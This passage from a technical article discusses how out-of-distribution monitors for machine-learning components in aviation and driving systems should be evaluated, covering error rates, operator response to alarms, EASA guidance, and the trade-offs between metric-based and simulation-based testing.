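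If an operator acts on a share *r* of correct alarms, the monitor and the operator together catch *r* × (1 − FNR) of the failures. If the operator acts on only 60% of correct alarms, a monitor with an FNR of 10% leads to the same 54% catch rate as one with an FNR of 46% and an operator who acts on every correct alarm.

The share *r* will probably change when the designer moves the threshold. An operator who finds that almost every alarm is false has less reason to act on the next one and less time to investigate it. For the monitor with normal scores from N(0,1) and OOD scores from N(2,1), lowering the threshold from 1.645 to 1.0 raises the detection rate from 64% to 84% and triples the number of false alarms. If the operator acted on 90% of correct alarms before the change, the monitor and operator together caught 58% of OOD inputs. They catch more at the lower threshold only if the operator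 still acts on more than 68% of correct alarms.

When a monitor rarely raises an alarm, people can come to trust it too much and stop watching for failures themselves. For example, a hypothetical driver notices half of all failures without a monitor. With a monitor that detects 64% of failures, the driver acts on 70% of the alarms but notices only 10% of the failures the monitor misses. The driver now catches 48% of failures in total, slightly fewer than before. If the driver acted on 90% of the alarms, the total would be 61%.

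These response rates are invented for illustration, and a designer can't look up the real ones. According to EASA's summary of guidance on flight decks, the probability of crew errors is impossible to predict, and designers should make errors less likely and help the crew recover from them. For a monitor, this means testing the alarms on the people who will use them, with alarms occurring as often as they will in service. A trial in which half of the alarms are genuine is a poor guide to how people will respond when only 1% are.

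### What European aviation guidance asks for

EASA's main published guidance on this subject is Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024). It covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision, and is presented as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance.

The paper asks applicants to design the system to monitor whether its inputs are within the specified operational design domain, in both range and distribution. Checking the limits may be easy for simple inputs, such as a table of sensor readings. For images, the paper suggests that an OOD detector could check this. Applicants should also monitor the model's outputs and its confidence, and record the results of all three checks.

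The paper expects a response as well as detection, and it distinguishes the conditions the machine-learning component was designed for from those the whole system was designed for. When conditions are outside the component's design but within the system's, something else should continue to deliver the intended behaviour. When they are outside the system's design, the intended function is no longer possible, and alerts and procedures should keep the operation safe.

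EASA's objectives on safety assessment and input monitoring set no maximum FPR or FNR. The applicant defines the metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. If the safety assessment is quantitative, the metrics should give a cautious estimate of how often the component will fail. Overall, the risk should be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system. For now, EASA accepts machine-learning components only in functions below the two highest levels of criticality.

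An applicant can derive a limit on the FNR from the risk the system is allowed to pose. Suppose the runway network makes a dangerous error in one landing in 1,000, and the safety assessment allows an uncorrected error in one landing in 100,000. The monitor and the fallback together must then correct 99% of the dangerous errors.

- If the fallback always works, the FNR per landing can be at most 1%.
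- If it works 99.5% of the time, the FNR can be at most about 0.5%. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 600 independent dangerous landings without a miss.
- If it works 98% of the time, no monitor is good enough.

The same assessment should include any danger from false alarms, such as extra abandoned approaches in busy airspace.

The guidance is still changing. A proposed Issue 03, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026), would extend it to advanced automation, where the user may be far away or absent. The automatic fallback matters more when nobody is there to respond. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Applicants should check the current versions of both documents for numerical requirements.

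### What error rates and system tests are good for

One can object that system-level results depend on the simulator and on the assumed penalties for errors. The braking result would change if the car needed time to stop or could drive on after a false alarm, and all 53 runs used the same street scene. FPR and FNR require no model of traffic or braking, and two laboratories can compare their monitors by running them on the same images.

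The objection is correct about the simulator, but error rates transfer less well than it implies. Guerin and colleagues warn that their measures are valid only for the model and conditions tested, and the same is true of error rates. With the same network and thresholds, the runway OOD monitor's FNR ranged from 0% to 85% across the four corruptions shown above.

Anyone who chooses a monitor by its error rates assumes that all misses are equally harmful, that false alarms reduce availability but do no other harm, and that the fallback works. Testers who use a simulation must at least state what happens after an alarm, so others can challenge it.

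Error rates are better evidence than safety gains of whether a monitor can recognise the inputs it is meant to flag. Testers can measure them on thousands of recorded images, repeat the test with little effort after every update, and see which kinds of input the monitor misses. Error rates also showed that two of the monitors above did no better than chance, which was hard to see from their safety gains.

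System tests are the better evidence for deciding whether to deploy a monitor, where to set its threshold and which fallback to use, because they can measure the harm from false alarms, late alarms and failed fallbacks. None of these affects the false negative rate.

The main weakness of simulation tests is that they can miss dangerous failures, which are rare. If one drive in 10,000 contains such a failure, a simulation of 3,000 ordinary drives will probably contain none. Testers therefore add faults on purpose, as in the braking test, and must then weight the results by how often each fault occurs in real use.

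Tests also need to include drives without faults. If faults occur in one drive in 1,000, and the monitor reduces driving time by 80% on those drives and by 2% on the rest, the drives without faults account for 96% of the total driving time lost.

Testers can use both kinds of evidence by putting measured error rates into a model of the system and varying the assumptions they are unsure about. In the landing example, the monitor is worth having if the alternative site is safe more than a third of the time. If testers estimate that chance at between 60% and 90%, the monitor is worth having across the whole range. If they estimate it at between 20% and 50%, the answer is uncertain, and the designer should improve or test the fallback before spending more effort on the monitor. Testers should also compare the monitor with one that raises the same number of alarms at random, because a system that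 stops often enough will avoid some accidents by luck.
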